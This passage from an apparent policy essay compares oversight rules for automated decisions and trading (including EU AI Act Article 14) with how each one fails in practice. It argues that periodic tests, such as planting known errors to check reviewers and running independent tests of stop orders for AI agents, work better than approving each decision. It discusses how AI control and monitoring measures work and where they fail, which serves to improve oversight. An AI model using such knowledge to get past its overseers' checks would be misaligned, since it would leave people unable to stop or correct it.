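| California's firing law | Have a person corroborate some decisions | The reviewer accepts whatever the software recommends |
| Article 14 | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | The people have the tools but not the time or confidence to use them |
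| Market Access Rule | Check orders automatically, review the controls and certify them | The limits are too loose to block anything |
| European trading rules | Be able to cancel all orders, and test the controls every year | The company chooses an easy test |

Tests also have an economic advantage over human approval as AI gets faster. If a company's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to approve each one, approval takes 50 hours of work a day. If the number of decisions grows tenfold, it takes 500. An annual test that takes 400 hours might need to become more thorough, but the hours it takes don't have to grow at the same rate. Companies therefore gain less by avoiding a duty to test than by avoiding a duty to approve each decision, and governments should find the duty to test easier to keep in force.

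The law could require tests of reviewers as well as machines. An inspector could slip 20 recommendations with known errors into a manager's normal workload. A manager who catches 90% of errors would find about 18 of them, while one who does no better than Anthropic's testers would find about three. Even this small test would usually distinguish real review from approval without checking, provided the manager didn't know which cases were planted. For AI agents, the law could similarly require independent tests of stop orders, like those Biyani and colleagues ran.

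Decisions that are rare and hard to reverse still need a person's approval, even when the system has passed its tests. A system that passes its annual test can still make an error that gets someone fired, so a person should review each case before the firing. No one can review every order from a program that sends 1,000 a second, so there the law can only require limits set in advance and a working way to stop the program.
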